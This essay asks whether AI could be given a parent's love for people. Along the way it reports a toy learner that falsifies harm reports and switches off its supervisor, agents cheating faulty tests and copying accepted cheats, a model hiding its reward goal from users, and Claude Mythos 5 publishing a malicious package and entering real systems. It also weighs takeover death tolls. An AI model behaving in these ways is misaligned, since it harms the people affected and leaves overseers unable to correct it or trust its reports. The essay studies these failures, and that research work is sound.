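The main objection is that the mothers would learn to exploit the simulation. If a mother is scored on how long her child lives, she might do best by shutting the child in an empty room, or by triggering a bug that stops the child from ageing. The mothers may learn either trick more easily than they learn to love the child.

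Evolution was less exposed to gaming of the test, because a mother's child really had to grow up and have children. Another reader of the essay said the difference is that evolution removes bad mothers, while an algorithm adjusts them. The author agreed that this was a serious difficulty, since an agent that remembers its failures and adapts can learn to game the test, and had no concrete idea for preventing it. A developer can repair each flaw in the test as it appears, but a simulated mother that still passes after a hundred repairs may have learned to love the child or may have found a flaw that nobody noticed.

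The proposal also leaves out how care for a simulated child would become care for people. Human parental feeling spreads to puppies and adopted children, which suggests care can extend beyond those it first developed for. But a mother agent's feeling might spread just as easily to other simulated creatures and never reach people.

### An experiment with thirsty people

Few experiments have tested these ideas, and no published work seems to have bred mother agents in this way. The closest attempt may be Balogh's, which reverses the roles. A mother network supervises a learner network, and Balogh asks whether the learner will keep caring for other people once the mother is gone. This tests whether training can pass on care, not whether selecting mothers can create it.

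In a tiny simulated world, a few people, with names like Anna and Béla, sometimes ask for water, and the learner has two steps to bring it. The water may be clean or poisoned. The learner can give someone water, replace the water, or do its own task for a reward. Serving clean water to the right person earns it thanks worth 3 points.

An obvious way to make the learner care is to fine it for doing harm. If the fine is *c* and the learner's own task pays *r*, it prefers the task to helping whenever

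*r* − *c* > 3

A fine of 1,000 therefore protects people only until the task's reward exceeds 1,003. Balogh proves that no fixed fine is enough if the task's reward can grow without limit. The alternative is to give the learner a separate measure of how acceptable each action is for the person affected, and a veto that removes the unacceptable actions. The learner then chooses among the rest according to its own preferences. As long as the measure is right, no reward is large enough to make the learner choose a harmful action.

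The measure has to include the later effects of each action. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the learner does its own task now, it harms nobody at that moment, but on the next step it can only give the person poison or let them go thirsty. It needs to replace the water first. A learner that judged only the immediate effect of each action did its own task instead.

One part of the experiment resembles the objection about exploiting a simulated child. Balogh gave two trained learners a new action, "hide", which earned high reward and falsified the report of what had happened to the thirsty person. The first learner's measure had come from such reports. It learned that hiding was fine and hid on almost every step, causing about 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm while the reported harm was zero. The second learner's measure depended on the person's actual state, and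 it never hid when hiding would hurt someone. The learners behaved differently because of what the developer measured, as the critics of mother agents would expect. But the programmer of a toy world can look up whether Anna has had a drink, while no one can look up whether a real person's life is going well.

Balogh's main test of transfer moved the learner from a narrow world to one with new people, poisoned water and other unfamiliar features, then raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60. The learner poisoned nobody in five runs with the veto, but three of the five runs without it still had poisonings at the end of the first stage in the new world, even though the measure was correct. The test failed the criteria Balogh had set in advance, partly because one of them required harm to be lower than was possible in that world. On a reading Balogh adopted afterwards, four of the runs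 had no avoidable harm and the fifth had a good deal.

The learner's treatment of its supervisor is less encouraging. In another version it could switch the mother network off. It preferred to do so whenever its reward for helping, divided by the reward for its own task, fell below

*γ*³*p* / (1 − *γ* + *γp*)

where *p* is the chance of a new request at each step and *γ* is how much the learner values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. With *p* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.95, the threshold is about 0.82. As thanks are worth 3 points, the learner switched its mother off once its own task paid more than about 3.7. It could be considerate towards thirsty people and still get rid of the one who was correcting it.

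These results come from a world with 27 kinds of situation, in which people supplied both the definition of harm and the rules of cause and effect. A real system would have to work out from ordinary language who needs what. Balogh also devised a rule that rejects any later learning that would erase the learner's judgements about harm. The rule preserved those judgements in the trials, but Balogh notes that it would preserve a wrong judgement just as well as a right one.

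The construction is also closer to LeCun's guardrails than to love. The veto stops the learner from doing what it would otherwise prefer, whereas a mother doesn't need a veto to stop her from selling her baby. A very capable system that wanted something its veto forbade would have a reason to look for a way round the veto, and Balogh's guarantees assume that the system can't tamper with it.

### Who is in charge?

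If developers did produce something like a mother's love in an AI, people would control the AI only in the narrow sense that a baby controls its mother, which is Hinton's example. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but it can't choose where the family lives, what food it gets or whether it has an operation. Crying also works only because she already cares, so what Hinton calls control is just her care. The Ayoreo newborns whose mothers buried them could cry too. An off switch, unlike a cry, would still be a check on an AI that had stopped caring, at least if the AI couldn't disable it.

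Loving parents often overrule or bribe their children for the children's own good. Hinton warned that a superior AI could control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. If that AI loved people like a parent, it would also have a motive to control them, such as stopping them from smoking, climbing mountains or marrying the wrong person.

Human children mostly outgrow this problem, because they become as capable as their parents and stop having to obey them. People would not catch up with a superintelligent AI, so they might remain in the position of small children for good. According to BetaKit, Hinton showed a slide in Toronto saying that such an AI would want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential". Li's objection about dignity and agency is strongest here, because people could be safe, healthy and well loved and still have lost control of their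 own lives.

The comment on *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* proposes, as a partial remedy, an AI that solves problems people can't and also teaches them to solve such problems themselves. Good parents similarly prepare a child to manage without them. This remedy would work less well for problems that no human could ever understand. An AI could also give great weight to what people say they want, even when it disagrees, but that is how a considerate person treats another adult, so parental love would be only part of the model.

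### Whose children?

A mother's love is for her own children. She may be kind to other people's children, but she usually won't spend her savings on them. In police records, small children were at greater risk from stepfathers than from genetic fathers. If an AI acquired a disposition like this, how it treated people would depend heavily on whom it regarded as its own.

One worrying possibility is that an AI would come to care about copies of itself. Under Hamilton's rule, identical copies have a relatedness of 1, so selection favours helping a copy whenever the copy gains more than the helper loses. Ordinary AI training doesn't follow Hamilton's rule, and a trained system need not care about its copies. But the scheme for breeding mother agents could encourage such care, because its suggested children are slightly altered versions of the agent. An agent that learned to protect them might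 well have learned to protect whatever resembles itself, which wouldn't include people.

This would also undermine Hinton's plan for dealing with dangerous AI. He accepts that some AIs won't care about people and that humans couldn't control them, and he hopes that the caring ones could. The plan requires caring AIs to side with people against rogue AIs. An AI with a strong attachment to its own kind might side with the rogue, particularly if the rogue was a copy of it.

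The evidence about human parents gives some reason for hope, because parents' capacity to love is partly separate from whom they love. Adoptive parents care intensely for unrelated children. Kin detection depends on cues, and developers could in principle choose cues that lead an AI to care about people. The cues would have to apply to all people. A company might train its AI to be devoted to its customers, or an army might train one to be devoted to its own side. Each AI could then care much less about everyone else, as loving parents do about strangers.

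Balogh's learner had a simple form of this problem. After learning to serve Anna and Béla by name, it failed a newcomer called Cili in a quarter to a third of cases. Balogh solved this by describing each person to the network only by their role in the situation, such as the one who is thirsty. A measure trained with two people then worked for 128 people without further training.

A measure trained on single requests still failed when two people needed help at once. If one person is waiting and two steps remain, the learner can safely spend the first step on its own task. If two are waiting, that delay leaves one of them without help. The measure rated the delay as acceptable anyway because it accounted for only one person. Parents of several children face such conflicts every day, and *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI*, which takes a parent's love as a reason for hope,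 lists them among the problems that love would leave unsolved. An AI that cared for everyone would still need a way to decide which of billions of people to help first.

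## What do AI systems show about motivations carrying over?

An AI that had learned to care for people would need to keep caring for them in situations its training never included. Nobody has an AI with anything like a mother's love to test, but researchers have put AI systems with simpler trained dispositions, such as collecting a coin or obeying a rule against cheating, in new environments and observed which dispositions lasted.

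### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a competent agent pursuing the wrong goal. The best-known agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

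Another of their games is closer to the human case. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Similarly, the human taste for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce and persists now that it is plentiful.

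An agent with the wrong goal can still score fairly well. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels after the coin had moved, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident, much as people who wanted only sex had children before contraception.

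Varying the coin's position during training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere. The mouse that learned to run to the corner of a maze needed more variation, and kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

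The original CoinRun training levels varied greatly, but none of them separated the coin from the right-hand wall. This suggests revising the idea that mothers come to value a child's wellbeing because the child rewards them in many ways. The number of cues may matter less than whether they sometimes occur without each other. A forager's child was sometimes smiling and sometimes feverish, sometimes in her arms and sometimes out of sight, so no single cue was always present with the child. This may be part of why parental love lasted, though nobody has tested it.

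### Bad training that spreads

Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models usually have a broad disposition before an experiment begins, because developers have trained them to be helpful, honest and harmless. A little further training on one kind of misconduct can undo much of that training. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write code with security holes. The model then deceived people, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

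Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, discussed this and later work with Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in mid-2026. He thinks part of the explanation is that a language model plays a character. The text it first learned from describes many people who are bad in general, and hardly any who secretly sabotage code but are otherwise kind and honest, so a generally bad character is the most likely fit for the new examples. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, its model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

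Harmless-looking examples can have the same effect. Evans's team trained a model on 90 facts that together described Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite soup and composer. No single fact identified him, but the model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views.

Mixing in good examples doesn't reliably prevent the problem and can hide it. In another experiment, most of the training recipes were normal, but those with fish or seafood contained something harmful. When asked how to make money quickly, the resulting model suggested freelancing, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Evans's team also tried further training on good behaviour, and prompts that gave an innocent reason for the bad examples. These models passed ordinary tests too, but the misconduct often came back when a prompt resembled the original training.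 So a model doesn't always settle on a simple, consistent character, and can learn to behave well in most contexts but badly in those that resemble its harmful training examples.

Human parents rarely change like this. A woman who starts falsifying her employer's accounts doesn't usually stop loving her children. Parental love seems fairly separate from a person's honesty or politics, whereas a model's good conduct may depend on one overall character, so that damage to one part spreads to the rest. However, these experiments retrained the models rather than simply moving them into new surroundings. They show that further training can easily dislodge a good disposition, which matters because developers keep training their systems. Without that training, the models might have kept the disposition.

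Anthropic's researchers found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. When they had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. Evans also describes cases in which a user asked the model about its goals. The model wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to maximize reward, then told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless.

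If that reasoning was accurate, the model had made the training score its own goal, which makes it unlike both the loving parent and the couple using contraception. The mother of the infertile child never adopted natural selection's criterion as her goal. Evans guesses that most sophisticated behaviour in today's models comes from the character they play, but that a motive to get reward may exist partly outside that character.

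### One accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which varied what the agents could see of other agents' work without changing the models' training. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, including one that correct code would fail because the test's listed answer was wrong. An agent could pass by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the listed answer. The instructions forbade this, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

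When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the file contained only honest work. These figures are for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model Vaid used in most of the experiments. Accepted cheats also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model in the study and in two open models.

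Vaid's results suggest that the accepted cheat worked both as permission and as a demonstration of how to pass. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval made a difference, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of them still cheated. Approval could also work without a demonstration, since 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

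When an agent has only its instructions to go on, the written rule is the main sign of what its developers approve of. Once the file showed that the system accepted cheating, most agents cheated too. Their training may therefore have given them a disposition to do what gets approved, which looked like a disposition to obey the rule until the rule and what was approved conflicted. People can be influenced this way too, but the Tapirapé custom of abandoning some newborns took effect before the parents had become attached to them. It is hard to imagine 94 per cent of mothers neglecting a three-year-old because a neighbour had done so without being punished.

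Cheating also spread when nobody labelled it as accepted. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One agent planted in each network always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12 per cent were cheating after three rounds.

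Vaid then gave agents a second problem and an empty file, to see whether the cheating would follow them.

| Who worked on the second problem | Cheated after an accepted cheat in the first problem | Cheated after an empty file in the first problem |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| A new agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on a second problem. The tendency to cheat therefore lasted within a conversation, but a new agent started with nearly the original disposition. This gives some protection as long as agents work in short, separate conversations, but systems that remember their earlier work for months would have less. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would do lasting damage if they entered a shared memory or the training data for new models.

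### Real computers that a model called simulated

Anthropic investigated a failure outside the laboratory in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four incidents, its Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

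The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It later found a free email service and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model generally described all this as happening on a simulated internet.

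The model could recognise the evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. But during the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model said its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays, with or without the signs. When a line stated outright that a host was live on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of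 those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Mythos 5 still had some restraint towards real people, since it mostly stopped when it had unambiguous evidence that they were real. Its mistake was in judging whether people were real, and its pursuit of the task seems to have biased that judgement. Human care also depends on first judging whom it applies to. A man who doesn't want to support a child may persuade himself that it isn't his, and avoid finding out. A parent who already loves a child has a strong reason to find out whether the child is in danger, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

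The model's persistence, however, carried over in full. Like the desire for sex when people use contraception, it no longer served its original purpose. Developers want an AI to finish tasks because this helps people, but here trying to finish the task harmed them.

The model's restraint also faded without repeated reminders. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task didn't name, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays. When the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. By contrast, the students who endured pain for a brother didn't need repeated reminders that he was their brother.

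Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional one. It became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised that its surroundings were real, but carried on in most replays. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide its actions or had a goal beyond the exercise.

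### Does good training spread too?

Evans expects narrow good training to spread in the same way as narrow bad training. He predicts that a misaligned model trained to behave very ethically in one small area would probably become more ethical elsewhere. But he says this would be less useful than it sounds, because an AI can be bad in many ways and developers want one detailed kind of good behaviour, almost without exception. If a billion people use a model and it behaves very badly towards one in a thousand, it affects a million people.

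Anthropic's investigation includes a modest result of the kind Evans predicts. Adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not part of the training. This may help to explain why Anthropic's newer models did better in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the company's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after saying that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it remains uncertain how they would treat a real company.

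The most parent-like behaviour was in Vaid's experiments, where seeing an accepted cheat swayed the other models, but Claude Opus 5.5 still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid thinks that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. But Anthropic may not have found a general method, because another 2026 study found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents in Vaid's experiments were also given the rule in their instructions, so the experiments tested whether a model would keep to a rule it had just read, whereas parents look after their children without written instructions.

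Good behaviour in tests seems to be some evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on one of its tests tended to do better with real users. Some models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they know that someone is watching. However, ordinary use is fairly similar to the tests, and OpenAI considers it a central open question how far its measurements apply to unfamiliar situations.

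An AI system may also have a consistent disposition that its developers didn't intend, such as favouring the company that made it, much as parents favour their own families. Evans's team asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its developer, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

### When the AI has the power

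In all these cases, people could still stop the AI. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and Mythos 5's session ended while it was preparing another. Vaid's agents worked in private copies of the task and could take at most 20 steps. None of the results shows how an AI would behave if it had as much power over its overseers as a parent has over a small child.

The forum essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the size of that gap with fork recognition. A network that has learned to recognise forks with three and five tines has a good chance of recognising one with four. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further from anything it has learned. According to the essay, a chatbot's good conduct would have to generalise about that far to extend from its training to running the world. Most of the experiments with language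 models tested much shorter distances, such as from one programming problem to the next.

The evaluation organisation METR has considered how much current safety depends on models' good dispositions. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

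A mother could easily harm her baby, so the baby's safety depends on her motivations. According to METR, people are safe from today's models mostly because the models can't do enough harm. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is also about ability. It says that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than the company believes, and that both abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

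AI systems that are safe only because their abilities are limited will not stay safe if those abilities keep growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger from AI systems that speed up research and development. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

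Experimenters can't safely give an AI real power over people to see what it does, and results from simulations are hard to interpret. A model that says its surroundings are simulated and then behaves badly may have done so only because it thought nobody was at risk, while a model that behaves well may have recognised a test. Mythos 5 adds another difficulty, since a model may say its surroundings are simulated when they are real.

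The forum essay proposes including such situations in training. Developers would write many varied scenarios. In one, a user might give the AI a persuasive reason to escape its developer's control. In another, the AI might realise that it could influence the people around it to run the world in ways those people would prefer, which is the temptation a loving parent faces. CoinRun offers some support for this approach, since a few levels with the coin in a new place taught the agent a great deal. But the essay warns that a capable reasoner might reject such lessons if they conflicted with the rest of its training.

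The CoinRun researchers also knew that moving the coin was the change to test. But before its models broke into real systems, Anthropic had never tested them on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

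## How much care would an AI need for people to be safe?

People might be safe with an AI powerful enough to overrule them even if it didn't love them as a mother loves her baby. Pigeons survive in towns where few people love them. Some AI researchers think people could survive alongside a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in much the same way, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. Others think that an AI that cared about people only a little would almost certainly care in the wrong way.

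### Three kinds of partial alignment

A partly aligned AI could put *a small weight on the right thing*, wanting people to flourish as they understand flourishing but wanting other things a million times more. It could instead put *a large weight on a related thing*, such as people's approval. Or it could have *the right motive in only some situations*, caring about people when it answers their questions but not when it runs a power grid.

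In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating partial alignment as a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time may not be 95 per cent nice, and it may not set aside a share of the future for people as a nice person would.

Parental love is mainly an example of caring a lot about something close to what evolution selected for. Parents came to care about their children instead of the spread of their genes, and the children did well because they were what parents cared about. People who build an AI can't count on the same luck. Parental love can also be an example of the right motive appearing in only some situations, as with the Ayoreo mothers who buried one newborn and brought up another with devotion. But it is weak evidence about whether people would be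 safe with an AI that cared about them only a little, because parents care enormously about their own children. How people treat strangers and animals, whom they don't love, is better evidence.

### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, relied on that evidence in online exchanges with Soares. By "kindness" he meant being willing to spend some of one's resources helping existing weak agents get what they want. Soares calls this *pseudokindness* because he thinks the ordinary word suggests too much.

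In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that an AI that had taken over would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing people. He thinks the most likely way for an indifferent AI to kill people is to build industry so fast that it wrecks the climate. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month. Because the universe is expanding, a month's delay would put some galaxies permanently out of reach, but only a minute fraction of the total.

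A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano says people would spend far more than that on many causes, including the environment and gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks people would collectively give weak agents well over a millionth, or $100 million a year. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as about 90 per cent confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth. Such an AI would be a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species we can examine.

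People also kill cows in vast numbers. Christiano answers that they do so for something they want quite a lot, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Soares thinks cows survive because people can't yet turn the same atoms into anything more useful. He notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the rest remain because some people like them. The horse example partly supports both views, since a little affection was enough to keep the species going but not to keep the population near its old size.

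A common objection is that human kindness to strangers and animals is only a misfire of love for kin and babies, so an AI without kin wouldn't have it. Christiano replies that this may explain how people became kind, but it doesn't show that AIs won't become kind. Training rewards AI systems for doing things people like and for appearing kind, and it has them imitate people, many of whom are kind. He sees no reason to think such training is less likely to produce some real kindness than attachment to babies was. People can also tell a stranger from a cousin and still care a little about both, so their kindness doesn't come simply from mistaking strangers for kin.

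That reply is good but incomplete, because misdirected care tends to follow the cues that produced the original feeling. Puppies, which look a little like babies, get much more human care than fish do. If an AI's kindness were a by-product of training on conversations, it might similarly favour whatever most resembled a satisfied user.

Yudkowsky has listed about ten features of human history that made people kind. For example, early humans needed to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of kinship, and used empathy to predict what others would do. He thinks an AI would be very unlikely to develop in the same way. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion. If many separate things each made people a little kinder, other minds probably have some such features of their own, and humans are less likely to be an exception. This depends on whether each cause adds some kindness by itself or all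 ten must be present together, which would make kindness rarer. Christiano thinks the causes add up, and nothing in the list suggests otherwise.

Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Natural selection shaped human motives before our ancestors were very clever, and it might have removed their kindness if it had continued to shape them as they became clever. Developers, by contrast, keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. Christiano accepts that long enough training on cases where kindness was a serious disadvantage would eliminate it, but he doubts that kindness to people is a disadvantage in ordinary training.

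He still thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and that allowing one would probably be a mistake even if nobody died. He does not consider pure indifference the most likely cause of death. AIs at war with one another might seize resources from people because a lead of a few days could decide the war. A fairly weak AI might have to kill or threaten people to win. An AI might also have a goal incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

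### Soares's reply

Soares agrees that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way might well give them an enjoyable future. But he objects that it could satisfy people's preferences in many other ways, most of which they would hate. For example, it might grant every wish, so that only the most careful people stayed alive and well. He also asks whether such an AI would let a baby grow up. A baby will grow up to want quite different things, so good parents need some idea of what a good life is and don't simply give the baby what it wants now.

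Soares doubts that even people are pseudokind. He says he might pay $5 for all the world's fish to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it about friendship before we satisfied its desires. When people are kind to the weak, they also have opinions about what the weak should become, and a kind AI would have different opinions about that.

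Christiano replies that most people would ask those they were helping, and try something else if the answer was no. Respecting someone's wishes usually includes leaving them some control over their own life, which doesn't require a complete theory of what is good for them. Soares answers that people might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would have refused at the start. A teenager with a foolish philosophy and the power to commit to it permanently could ruin their own life even if nobody overruled them.

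Christiano and Soares partly apply different standards. Christiano asks whether people would find the result as bad as death, while Soares asks whether it would be good by the standards people would hold if they were wiser. A small, static human colony might pass Christiano's test and fail Soares's. The exchange made Soares slightly more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them. But he still doubts that other minds would naturally come to respect others' wishes the way humans do.

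Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that an AI might see nothing special about the people who happen to exist. If it could make beings that were better by its own standards, its kindness might lead it to make them instead. Parents are the best counterexample, since a mother doesn't want to exchange her daughter for a better child. But concern for animals is often less personal. People work hard to save an endangered species and pay little attention to what any one of its members wants. An AI that cared about humanity in this way might protect the species while neglecting the individual people in it.

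### The AI that lacked only a taste for novelty

In their 2025 version of the argument, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers capable of getting everything else right could almost certainly stop the AI before it acted on the mistake. They use the example to argue that giving an AI most human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight.

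They also list ways an AI could care slightly about "free people getting what they want". It might fulfil people's wishes for spite and revenge along with their wishes for love. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its care for people would also interact with its other preferences. People who love nature might still want to remove parasites that torment their hosts, and an AI that was fond of humans might likewise want to change some things about them.

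*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a related result. Suppose people care about several features of the world, but an AI's goal includes only some of them, and more of any included feature always counts as better. If the AI's improvements converge, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because the AI keeps moving resources from those features to the ones in its goal.

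The theorem concerns values that are missing altogether, so it doesn't show that a small weight is useless. The novelty example also depends on the AI pursuing a list of good things. A mother who has never wanted to dance can still pay for her daughter's dancing lessons, because she cares about her daughter, who wants to dance. An AI that cared about people this way would notice that they were bored. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers wouldn't have to specify every human value if they could make an AI want whatever people are trying to achieve. They think this might be possible in principle, but not with today's training methods.

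A further assumption is that the AI looks for the best option it can find. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models an AI whose idealised training guarantees that its values pass some test of resemblance to human values. The paper identifies conditions under which developers would still release a system that drives human value below a catastrophic level as its power grows. It recommends designs that limit how hard the system optimises, such as a *quantilizer*, which might choose at random from the best tenth of ordinary plans instead of taking the best one.

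An AI of this kind may be hard to sell. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that companies want systems that don't give up on hard problems, because those are the most profitable. He adds that the easiest course for a lazy AI might be to build a successor that isn't lazy.

### What a small weight buys

Suppose an AI gives people a share *x* of its resources and keeps the rest for its other goals. It puts weight *w* on people and 1 − *w* on everything else. If every doubling of resources brings the same extra satisfaction, for people and for its other goals alike, returns are logarithmic and the AI maximises

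*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *x*)

The best division is the one at which a little more would do equal good on either side:

*w* / *x* = (1 − *w*) / (1 − *x*)

This gives *x* = *w*. An AI with a weight of one trillionth on people gives them a trillionth of everything.

If returns are linear, each extra unit is worth as much as the last, and the AI maximises

*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*) = (1 − *w*) + (2*w* − 1)*x*

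When *w* is below one half, 2*w* − 1 is negative, so giving people anything lowers the AI's total. The AI therefore gives them nothing, even at a weight of 0.49. If satisfaction grows with the square root of resources, the result lies in between, and people's share is roughly *w*² for small weights.

| How satisfaction grows | People's share if *w* is 0.4 | People's share if *w* is a millionth |
|---|---|---|
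| Linearly | Nothing | Nothing |
| With the square root | 31% | About a trillionth |
| Logarithmically | 40% | A millionth |

The hope that an AI that cares a little about people would leave them a little of the future therefore assumes diminishing returns. One critic illustrated the linear case with someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples.

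The critic was replying to Ryan Greenblatt, whose *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, discusses how many people would die in a takeover. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would use a small share of its resources to keep people alive, however rich it became.

Even an AI with linear returns might spare people if it objected to killing them, which is different from wanting to give them things. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each living human it kills, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself and 10 for each star it gives to people. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as giving up eight million stars, so it would sacrifice a lot to avoid killing them. But it would never give people a spare star, because it gets a hundred times as many points from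 keeping it. This is closer to how parents feel, since they refuse to trade away their child's life and don't work out what share of their income it deserves. The commenter thinks there is only about a 1 per cent chance that training would produce such preferences in an AI that took over.

### Sunlight and galaxies

A superintelligence might surround the Sun with solar collectors, and Yudkowsky calculates how much energy it would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output, so the AI would lose that fraction. He compares this with asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.

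Commenters objected that Arnault gives large sums to charity, and that people would only be asking to keep something they already had. But Yudkowsky argues only that Arnault's wealth alone gives no reason to expect any particular gift. Arnault could afford about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, but he could spend $77 on far more things than that. Yudkowsky complains that people answer this argument by saying that AIs will "love us like parents". Whether an AI will care about people at all is a separate question, and the size of the Sun matters only if it will.

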